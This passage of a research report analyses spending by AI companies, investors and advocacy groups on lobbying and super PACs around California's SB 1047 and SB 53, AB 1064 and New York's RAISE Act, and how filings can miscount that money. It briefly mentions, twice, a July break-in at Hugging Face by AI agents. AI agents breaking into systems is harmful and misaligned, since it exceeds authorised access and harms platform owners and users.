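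Most of that money went to a different fight, over two journalism bills. One, AB 886, would have made large platforms pay news publishers for using their work, and Google stood to lose tens of millions of dollars a year or more, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). The other would have raised an estimated $500 million a year from several technology companies. Google gave $7 million of its lobbying money to the Computer and Communications Industry Association and another $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and both groups ran advertisements against the bills. Both bills died after Google agreed to put $55 million over five years into a fund for newsrooms and $70 million into an AI programme.

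After those two payments, Google had about $950,000 left for other lobbying, and its filing for the quarter lists more than 30 bills. It had averaged $261,000 a quarter earlier in the year, so SB 1047 could probably explain less than $700,000 of the increase, and the true figure is likely smaller. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told LAist that Google's lobbying seemed more focused on the journalism bills, and that its effort against his bill happened mostly online and on social media. Counting the whole quarter's spending as opposition to SB 1047 would overstate the amount spent against the bill more than tenfold.

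The same money also inflates the statewide total. The Computer and Communications Industry Association reported nearly $7.4 million of lobbying in 2024, and $7 million of it came from Google.

Other companies' lobbying totals also limit how much they could have reported spending on SB 1047. OpenAI, which first lobbied in California in 2024, reported $140,000 for that year. Meta reported almost $366,000 for the third quarter, on all subjects. If the trade groups spent Google's payments on the journalism bills, then Google, OpenAI and Meta could have reported at most about $1.5 million for SB 1047 over those periods. Trade associations and investors spent additional money, but their filings don't show how much went to the bill either.

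### SB 53

Wiener came back in 2025 with the narrower SB 53. Two AI safety groups, Encode Justice and Secure AI Project, sponsored it with Economic Security California Action. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the last week before the vote, lists Anthropic among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended.

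The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, and the computer industry association reported $60,000, according to state filings cited in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025). These sums cover every bill the groups worked on and end before the session's final weeks, when lobbying usually peaks.

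Anthropic's spending shows how easily lobbying figures can be misread. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that the company spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence SB 53. But CalMatters gives about the same figure for all of Anthropic's lobbying in the state that year, and California doesn't require companies to report spending by bill. Counting the $200,000 as industry spending against SB 53 would get both the amount and the direction wrong, since Anthropic endorsed the bill.

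The committee's analysis is better evidence of what the opposition achieved than any of these amounts. It lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". These changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases where harm occurs. For example, a developer whose model weights (the files that make up a trained model) were stolen would have to report the theft only if somebody died or was injured as a result.

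The analysis doesn't identify who asked for each change. Wiener didn't answer the San Francisco Public Press's request for records of contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The Assembly passed the narrowed bill 59 to 7 and the Senate accepted it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

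### AB 1064

In the same weeks the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Children's safety groups campaigned for the bill, so the technology industry's opposition wasn't a response to AI safety advocacy in the sense that matters to our funder. A search for lobbying against AI safety bills would probably still include it.

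The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital advertisements about California politics in three months, according to Lima-Strong. More than two dozen directly attacked AB 1064. TechNet spent about $10,000 on advertisements against the bill. Common Sense Media, which supported it, reported spending over $94,000 on lobbying for AB 1064 and other bills in the first half of the year.

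Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, claims that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found the number hard to verify, though Google and Meta both reported lobbying on the bill and spent much more in the second half of the year. Bauer-Kahan also said that this spending had kept the bill from reaching the governor, but it did reach Newsom, who vetoed it. He wrote in his veto letter that the restrictions were so broad that they could amount to a total ban on minors' use of AI. The industry had made a similar argument, but he might have reached the same conclusion by reading the bill.

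### The RAISE Act from passage to amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul could hold the bill until the end of the year and then make her signature conditional on changes, known as chapter amendments, that she negotiated privately with its sponsors. This gave opponents six months to focus their lobbying on her.

The American Innovators Network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 that year with firms to lobby in Albany and across the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One of the firms, J Strategies, agreed to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" through social media, petitions and community outreach. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads about New York bills. Field (2025),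 *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported from Meta's public database that the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads in the weeks before the governor's decision. Those ads may have reached more than two million people.

These sums total roughly $400,000, about 3 percent of what the Uber-backed group reported for its insurance campaign in half a year. The contracts probably also covered work on other bills.

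The largest companies, including Alphabet and Meta, also lobbied in New York. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending there on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). No AI developer was among the state's ten biggest lobbying clients in 2025, and the tenth-biggest spent $1.8 million, according to the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government's *Preliminary Lobbying Spending Reaches New Pinnacle* (2026). Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, a month after the act passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Its registration isn't evidence of opposition, since it supported SB 53 that same year.

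Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The bill's sponsors introduced the rewrite in January, and she signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The sources for the main changes below are the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two texts, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the San Francisco Public Press.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
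|---|---|---|
| Companies with the strictest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some warnings before harm occurs | Within 72 hours, mostly once harm has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
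| Regulator | Homeland security division | New financial services office that can write further rules |

The revenue threshold would exempt a company that trains very large models but sells little, such as Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Cooley also reports that the amendments removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit, but the San Francisco Public Press's list of changes doesn't include an audit, so the requirement may come from an earlier draft.

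Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, while the San Francisco Public Press describes the amendments as gutting the law. Both have a point. Developers must still publish their safety plans, and New York gained a regulator with broader powers than California's. But the legislature gave up most of the early warnings and the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the only provision that could have stopped a company from releasing one.

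### Did the money change the text?

The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, thinks industry pressure mattered. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and he described a flood of online advertisements and text messages. His account is better evidence than a spending total because he took part in the negotiations, but he also had a reason to blame outside money for a compromise he had accepted.

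People on both sides of the bill helped Hochul raise money for her re-election at the time. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor and later the super PACs' target, co-hosted an October fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for her. Hochul then travelled to San Francisco to raise donations with help from Ron Conway, an investor and major backer of Leading the Future, and from the president of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the act. None of this money counts as lobbying, so lobbying records omit contributions as large as the American Innovators Network's contracts.

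Hochul may have had other reasons. By December Newsom had signed SB 53, and a governor could reasonably want developers to face the same definitions in both states. Gounardes confirmed that her office insisted on California's approach. The provisions New York imported match California's text by about 95 percent, according to the San Francisco Public Press. President Trump had also just signed his order against state AI laws, which gave governors another reason for caution.

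If Hochul did mainly copy California, the spending that weakened New York's law may have taken place in Sacramento. California's legislators had narrowed the incident reports and cut the penalties to satisfy SB 53's opponents, and New York then adopted much of the result. Even complete New York filings could not record that effect. An analyst who compared the state's spending with its outcome would attribute changes that lobbyists may already have won in California to about $400,000 of spending in New York. The state records therefore establish that opponents spent money and that the law became weaker in ways they wanted, but not that the spending weakened the law.

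Despite the opposition, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill at the end of October 2026 that goes further than the first one as Hochul rewrote it. Independent licensed examiners would assess developers, and a state office could limit the computing power developers use for training and automated AI research when it saw a risk of catastrophe, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would also cover companies based on what they spend on frontier models, which would bring firms without products back under the rules. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that public alarm and a year of incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents, had strengthened the case for it.

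## Who funds the AI super PACs, and what have they spent?

Super PAC filings, unlike lobbying reports, show which side of a race the money supported, but the totals are hard to pin down. Bloomberg's post-election figures, which NDTV Profit republished, put Leading the Future and Public First at more than $117 million combined, with Public First ahead. The two networks reported only about $64 million in independent expenditures on federal candidates, and there Leading the Future's committees were ahead, with about $38 million to Public First's $26 million. Whether the industry or its critics spent more on the midterms therefore depends on which figures one uses.

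### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future's main committee raises money but buys no advertisements. It passes the money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans, according to the *Leading the Future* page in Citation Needed's database of political spending. A third committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns against stricter rules and doesn't disclose its donors.

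Four people gave $75 million, nearly all the money that the super PACs have disclosed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000.

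All the large gifts arrived on three days, the last in February 2026. The main committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March, according to *Leading the Future* (2026), a page of the news outlet Transformer's campaign finance tracker. By mid-October the total had grown by only about $440,000, which could be mostly interest. Greg Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said in October that he wouldn't donate again, according to NDTV Profit. Because the total depends on when four donors give, it is a poor gauge of how the industry's hostility changes from month to month.

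These are also personal gifts, and OpenAI itself isn't among the named donors, so it's hard to say how much to attribute to the company. Citation Needed credits an AI company with $25 million, the sum of the Brockmans' gifts. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a program that matches donors to companies by the employer they list. Anna Brockman's entry lists none, so this method would attribute $12.5 million to OpenAI.

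### The $125 million

At the end of January 2026 the network announced it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet. The main committee's year-end report, published by the FEC (2026), shows $50.3 million received, $11.0 million paid out and $39.3 million left. Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts bring the outside money that reached the super PACs to about $51 million. About $74 million of the announced total does not appear in the super PACs' filings.

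The three super PACs held just under $50 million at the end of the year, so about $20 million of the announced cash must have been elsewhere. Some of it was probably in the nonprofit, Build American AI. NOTUS reports that the main committee gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, the same as it gave each of the other two super PACs. But those three gifts would add up to $15 million, more than the committee paid out in total.

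Nonprofit money is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the network had actually received $125 million and had $70 million left at New Year, it would have spent $55 million, but the super PACs had paid less than $1.5 million to anyone outside the network by then. Build American AI and any other nonprofits would have had to spend more than $53 million in about four months, far more than the super PACs later spent on every federal race of 2026. More likely, much of the $125 million was pledges that donors hadn't yet paid.

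By April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That was about $15 million more than in January, although Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million since New Year. The January total therefore probably included about $10 million of their gift as a pledge. One or both totals may also have included Brockman's second $25 million, which never arrived.

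The announced figure has circulated more widely than the filed one. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, claims in a complaint to the FEC that wealthy technology investors have "spent over $125 million funding" the network. For a funder estimating how much opposition money existed on a given date, the filed receipts are the better starting point, and the announced figure is best treated as an upper bound.

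### From donor to advertisement

One payment shows how the same dollar can appear in several totals. On 15 December 2025 the main committee sent Think Big $5 million from the gifts it had received that autumn. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) records that Think Big paid Lantern Production Consultants $124,722.22 on 13 February 2026 for digital advertising against Alex Bores, and reported the payment the next day. The main committee didn't send its second $5 million until 24 February, so the money for the advertising must have come from the first transfer or from Conway's gift.

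If it came from the transfer, the $124,722 counts as money raised by the main committee, money paid out by the main committee, money raised by Think Big and money spent by Think Big. Think Big also reported that spending twice, first in the quick notice and then in its regular report. Adding up what each committee in the network had raised by mid-October 2026 gives about $124 million, but only about $77 million had come in from outside. (The resemblance to the announced $125 million is a coincidence, because most of the transfers happened after that announcement.)

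Citation Needed puts the network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million by adding $75.1 million for the main committee, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But this counts $5 million twice, because the main committee transferred that amount to Think Big in December. Without the double count, the total is $75.8 million, which matches the named gifts.

Public records don't show where the money went after it reached Lantern. Think Big's filing splits the payment into $113,611.11 and $11,111.11. If an agent kept 10 percent of each sum, that would leave $102,250 and $10,000 for advertising. Some of the money was therefore probably commission, but the filing doesn't separate fees from airtime.

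Viewers would often not know that an AI super PAC's advertisement had anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune describes an American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, that praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, put the cost of airing it at about $372,000. American Mission's filings show about $747,000 in spending for Gober through late February because they also cover production, other advertisements and other costs. Media-tracking data would therefore capture only about half of the spending on him.

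### What Leading the Future's committees reported

The FEC's post-election reports cover 15 October to 23 November and were due on 3 December. The table below uses the last reports before the election for money raised, paid out and held. Figures for independent expenditures run through the election because committees must report them within a day or two. All figures are in millions of dollars.

The main committee's figures run to 14 October and come from *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), in which the Lebanese outlet Libnanews summarizes an FEC statement. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) covers the Think Big committee to the same date, and its *Building the Future* (2026) covers the Building the Future committee to 30 September.

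| Committee | Raised | Paid out | Cash on hand | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (main committee) | 75.98 | 52.16 | 23.82 | 0 |
| Think Big | 25.03 | 23.09 | 1.94 | 18.79 |
| American Mission (partly estimated) | about 22.8 | about 14.5 | about 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Building the Future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Whole network, without transfers | about 76.7 | about 42.7 | about 34 | about 37.6 |

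The first three figures for American Mission are estimates. The main committee had given $47 million to other committees, including $24.5 million to Think Big, so American Mission probably received the remaining $22.5 million on top of Lonsdale's $250,000. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, gives $34 million in cash across the network. Subtracting what the other two committees held leaves about $8.2 million for American Mission.

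Bloomberg's total of at least $54 million fits these figures if it includes everything the network paid to outsiders. The network had paid them about $43 million by mid-October, and another $11 million in the last weeks of the campaign would make up the difference. Some of that money was not spent on advertisements about federal candidates. Think Big, for example, had paid out at least $4.3 million more than its independent expenditures. The main committee also gave $3 million to a state-level committee, American Mission Florida, and the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

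Citation Needed now counts $5.2 million in late spending for Darline Graham in South Carolina, though published totals differ. About half came from Building the Future, which had reported no money two weeks before it began to advertise.

### Meta's own committees

Meta runs its own committees, which work on state races. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, reported on the first two in autumn 2025. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California focuses on that state, and the American Technology Excellence Project aims to fight AI laws across the country. By June 2026 Meta also had committees in Texas and Illinois, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which is also the source for the amounts below, in millions of dollars.

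| Committee | Raised | Spent by June 2026 | Cash on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | 45 | dormant | up to 45 |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | 20 | dormant | up to 20 |
| Forge the Future (Texas) and Making Our Tomorrow (Illinois) | – | 1.9 | – |

CalMatters counted the same $20 million gift in its $39 million total for California in 2025. More than $1.2 million of the $1.9 million went to Texas primaries for the legislature and statewide offices such as comptroller, according to The Texas Tribune.

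Meta had set aside $65 million, among the largest sums in the industry and more than all of Leading the Future's independent expenditures, but had spent almost none of it by June, five months before the election. The June figures probably understate its final spending, since CalMatters found in October that Google and Meta had spent heavily on California's legislative races.

An estimate of backlash depends on whether it counts money raised or money spent, because unspent money can still deter legislators. A legislator who knows that Meta has $45 million for state races may drop a bill before the company spends anything. But money can also go unspent because its owner found no race worth entering, and the size of the balance doesn't show which explanation is right.

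### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started Public First to counter Leading the Future, a few months after that group began. Its structure is similar to Leading the Future's. A super PAC also called Public First collects money, Jobs and Democracy PAC spends it mainly for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC spends it for Republicans. The nonprofit Public First Action finances all three.

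The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from Transformer's *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* (all 2026). They run to 30 September, except for independent expenditures, which run to 1 December or later.

| Committee | Raised | Paid out | Cash on hand | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4.91 | 4.43 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | 20.74 | 20.07 | 0.67 | 18.49 |
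| Defending Our Values PAC | 8.41 | 7.77 | 0.63 | 7.88 |
| Whole network, without transfers | about 29.7 | about 27.9 | about 1.8 | about 26.4 |

Anthropic staff are the largest group of named donors. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, another employee gave $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, gave $600,000 across the three committees. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also gave amounts from $5,000 to $250,000. Sorting donations by employer would therefore attribute to Meta and OpenAI some money that supports stricter rules, although the companies themselves may lobby against such rules.

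But most of the super PACs' money came from the nonprofit, Public First Action, which gave them about $24.3 million, roughly four-fifths of everything they received from outside. Citation Needed's tracker, *Public First*, missed part of this money, so in October it listed the network as having raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million, almost twice as much.

Public First Action's organisers said the group had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that in February, and the other $60 million came from donors whose names are mostly not public. Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation on 21 July, according to Libnanews, bringing its total to $40 million.

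Sledge writes that Anthropic's money cannot go toward elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* quotes a narrower condition, a ban on using the money to "influence federal elections", which would leave room for state races. Either way, if Public First Action kept to the condition, none of the $24.3 million in its super PACs came from Anthropic, and almost all of it came from people the public can't identify. But when Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, other donors' gifts can go to the super PACs instead.

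The FEC filings show more clearly who paid for the industry's campaign ads than who paid for its critics' ads, though Build American AI, on the industry side, also hides its donors. Outsiders can't check how much of Public First's money came from AI companies' employees, philanthropists who already fund AI safety work, or others. A funder should check whether her own grantees or fellow donors contributed before treating this money as independent support for AI safety.

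Guardrails Alliance is a smaller group on the same side, founded by Democratic organisers with backing from technology workers. It campaigns for AI safety rules, workers' rights and limits on AI billionaires' influence over elections. It had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

### Why the spending totals disagree

Public First's own figure of more than $63 million is hard to check. Its super PACs reported about $26.4 million in independent expenditures and had less than $2 million left at the end of September. Most of the other $37 million must have gone through the nonprofit, unless the nonprofit gave the super PACs more money in October. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit can praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without reporting to the FEC if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat". Outsiders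 may therefore be unable to check the $63 million until they can see the nonprofit's annual tax return.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised and $54 million spent by 17 PACs up to 12 June. The filings of Leading the Future's network and the sums listed for Meta come to about $142 million. The rest of the $237 million must come from other groups, or from announced totals that do not yet appear in filings. The project's $54 million equals Bloomberg's figure for Leading the Future alone five months later, but the two figures cover different groups and dates, so neither confirms the other.

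Even the totals for a single candidate differ between sources. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks for and against Bores, out of $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Transformer's current pages for the committees give $23.2 million, because they list $15 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC where Citation Needed had $13.2 million. Late and amended reports could explain the difference.

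The two networks have also backed the same candidate. American Mission spent $220,617 in early June on Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, according to another of the FEC's *24/48 Hour Reports* (2026). Defending Our Values PAC spent $808,341 supporting him. Anyone who counts Leading the Future's support for Hern as opposition to safety policy has to explain why the other network spent nearly four times as much to help him.

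### The Delaware companies

In the two payment reports described above, Think Big paid Lantern, and American Mission paid Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies gave box-number addresses in the Reno, Nevada, area. They appear to be the firms at the centre of the complaint the Campaign Legal Center filed on 5 May 2026.

Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) claims that each super PAC pays nearly all its money, for many kinds of goods and services, to a single company set up shortly after the super PAC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) puts the share at more than 90 percent, or over $10 million in the first months of 2026. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and list mail centres as their official locations. By late October,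 more than $30 million had passed through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's account of The Intercept's analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The dispute is over whether naming the Delaware companies satisfies the duty to disclose payees. In its complaint, the Campaign Legal Center alleges that it doesn't, because neither company looks like a genuine vendor dealing with the super PAC at arm's length.

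The filings list the $30 million, its donors, and the candidates it was meant to help or hurt, but not who made the advertisements or how much the intermediaries kept. For a backlash estimate, this gap matters less than the hidden donors do. If the intermediaries kept a large share as fees, voters saw less advertising than the totals suggest, and an estimate that converts dollars into political effect would be too high.

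### Compared with other political money

The AI networks were among the largest single-issue groups in the midterms but far from the largest spenders. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit. That is about three times Bloomberg's figure for Leading the Future and more than both AI networks combined. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times the two networks' combined total.

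MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, paid out $471 million in 2026, according to its post-election report, published by the FEC (2026). It paid out about $171 million of that between 15 October and 23 November, more than the two AI networks spent on the whole election by Bloomberg's count.

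## What commercial stakes does the spending serve?

AI companies' lobbying reports cover chip exports, military contracts, electricity, copyright and children's use of chatbots as well as AI safety. Spending on those other subjects is ordinary commercial lobbying, so it doesn't measure backlash against safety policy. The reports don't divide spending by subject, so the closest substitute for a dollar figure is a count of the issues that companies list.

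### Sorting the issues

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April through June lists 25 distinct issues, far more than most filers do. Some are bills, and others are broad phrases such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". The table below puts each issue in one class and, for comparison, does the same for two shorter lists from the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) has a single line under the computing code, covering four subjects: AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. Nvidia's report for the same quarter covered about eight subjects.

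| Class of issue | Anthropic, April–June 2026 | OpenAI, October–December 2025 | Nvidia, October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules | 2 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Export controls | 6 (24%) | 0 | 2 (25%) |
| Procurement and military use | 3 (12%) | 0 | 0 |
| Child safety | 2 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Data centres and energy | 1 (4%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Copyright | 0 | 1 (25%) | 0 |
| Antitrust | 0 | 0 | 1 (12.5%) |
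| Tax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, or too broad to place | 11 (44%) | 2 (50%) | 4 (50%) |

These are shares of mentions, not of dollars, and some mentions may represent a single phone call and others most of a lobbyist's quarter. Quartz (2026) confirmed that Anthropic spent $1.97 million. Splitting that evenly across mentions would put about $158,000 on frontier safety rules, but there is no reason to think the company divided its effort evenly.

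Sorting the entries into classes also took judgement. Anthropic's two safety entries are "oversight" and "legislation, regulations and standards", and neither names a bill. Three entries under "other" concern security, including an AI National Security Safeguards Act, and could contain duties for frontier developers. Counting them would raise the safety share from 8 to 20 percent. The rest of "other" is four entries on jobs, three annual defence, intelligence and budget bills, and one entry on health care. The export class includes distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model, because the report twice pairs the two subjects.

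Anthropic lists many issues under several of the form's codes, for a total of 76 lines. Counting every line instead of every distinct issue barely changes the shares, with safety still at 8 percent and export controls at 24 percent.

One entry covers procurement by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, but the report lists contacts only with Congress, the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. Talks with contracting staff below the senior ranks would not count as lobbying, so the company's dealings over military contracts could be more extensive than the report shows.

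Press accounts of the third quarter of 2026 give examples rather than full lists, so they can't be used to calculate percentages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, OpenAI's lobbying subjects included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight, and antitrust protection for sharing information. At least two of those are frontier safety matters, while the line from 2025 had none that an outsider could identify. OpenAI may have begun to lobby more on safety, or may only have begun to describe its work more fully. Infobae links the cybersecurity work to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

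The antitrust entry is hard to classify. Competitors might need legal protection to exchange information about dangerous behaviour in their models, and safety advocates could reasonably support that. The same protection could also help the largest companies cooperate in ways that hurt smaller ones. Gold put the labs' antitrust lobbying in her headline.

In the third quarter, Nvidia lobbied on 6G networks, "responsible AI design", competition policy, quantum computing and export controls. Anthropic lobbied on, among other subjects, the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill, the AI Overwatch Act on chip exports, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers bear the cost of their electricity.

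The older technology companies list more lobbying subjects, with even less about frontier models. Axios reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Microsoft lobbied on AI in education, tax, digital trade, children's online safety, software patents, cloud computing and copyright. Meta's subjects included encryption and cross-border data flows. Apple also had a record third quarter, spending $3.1 million, partly on bills that would require app stores to check users' ages.

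### Chips

Export controls are the largest identifiable class in Anthropic's report and probably the most valuable one for Nvidia, since an estimated $50 billion in sales to China was at stake. Nvidia also had new reasons to lobby late in 2026. After a scandal involving its chief executive, members of both parties pushed for investigations and for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A funder should therefore not assume that AI safety groups provoked any jump in Nvidia's fourth-quarter spending.

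She may still have to decide whether chip controls are part of what she funds, because classifying lobbying by subject doesn't settle that. Nvidia's export lobbying isn't aimed at safety plans, incident reports or audits, but some people who worry about AI risk have also campaigned for chip controls. If her grantees do, part of Nvidia's lobbying opposes their work, and she needs to move that part out of the baseline.

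### Who sits inside the totals

Broad counts of AI lobbying include many companies that no frontier safety rule would affect. Tanglis and O'Grady sorted the corporate clients in their 2025 data by industry, counting each lobbyist-client pair.

| Industry | Lobbyist-client pairs | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 1,448 (30%) | 200 | Microsoft, Intuit, Adobe |
| Media and entertainment | 434 (9%) | 54 | Meta, Google, News Corp, Netflix |
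| Financial services | 382 (8%) | 58 | Andreessen Horowitz, cryptocurrency firms, card issuers |
| Defence (overlaps with other groups) | 259 | 57 | Anduril, Palantir, L3Harris |

The percentages cover corporate clients only. Including unions, universities and advocacy groups lowers the software and services share to about 24 percent of all pairs. The industry labels also don't reflect divisions over AI policy. Meta and Google are grouped with newspapers and streaming services, some of which want payment for the work that AI companies train on. Andreessen Horowitz, a main funder of Leading the Future, counts as a financial company.

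Few of the pairs belong to the companies that frontier rules would bind. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of the biggest employers of AI lobbyists, which ends at 28, so each had at most 28. Together the six companies account for less than 5 percent of the 6,110 pairs. Trade groups lobby for them too, and the US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 AI lobbyists. But the Chamber also represents banks, hospitals and shops, and the list includes the drug makers' association, the American Hospital Association, Walmart and a retail trade group.

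Data centres are a fast-growing subject of AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 lobbyists who mentioned them in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025, about 11 percent of that year's AI lobbyists. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. A second group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, formed in November 2025 with members including Microsoft, ExxonMobil, Duke Energy and Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) links OpenAI's recruitment of lobbyists from Meta, TikTok and Google to fights over data centres and energy use.

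By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A rule that raised those costs by 1 percent would cost the company about $9 billion, while the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million. The penalty alone understates what a safety law could cost, because companies also pay to comply and may fear a stricter law later. Still, a company with commitments of that size would lobby on electricity prices and building permits whatever safety advocates did.

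The residents who object to data centres are also a separate group from the advocates of AI safety laws. They complain about power bills, water and noise, so an AI company that hires lobbyists to answer them is responding to opposition to its buildings. Someone who funds incident-reporting laws did not cause that opposition and has little reason to count it against the value of her funding.

AI lobbying totals include copyright holders as well as the companies they are suing. Musicians, publishers and others have brought at least 41 lawsuits accusing AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic of training on their work, according to Bloomberg Government. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, a level similar to Nvidia's. Its chairman, Mitch Glazier, says the administration moved towards the recording industry's view between May and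 December of that year. An association of academic publishers hired a Washington lobbying firm in the last quarter, partly because people have begun asking chatbots for medical advice.

Political spending by the record industry could raise AI companies' costs, which some AI safety advocates might welcome, but its purpose is to get musicians paid. It therefore counts as neither support for safety rules nor opposition to them.

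### Support and opposition from the same companies

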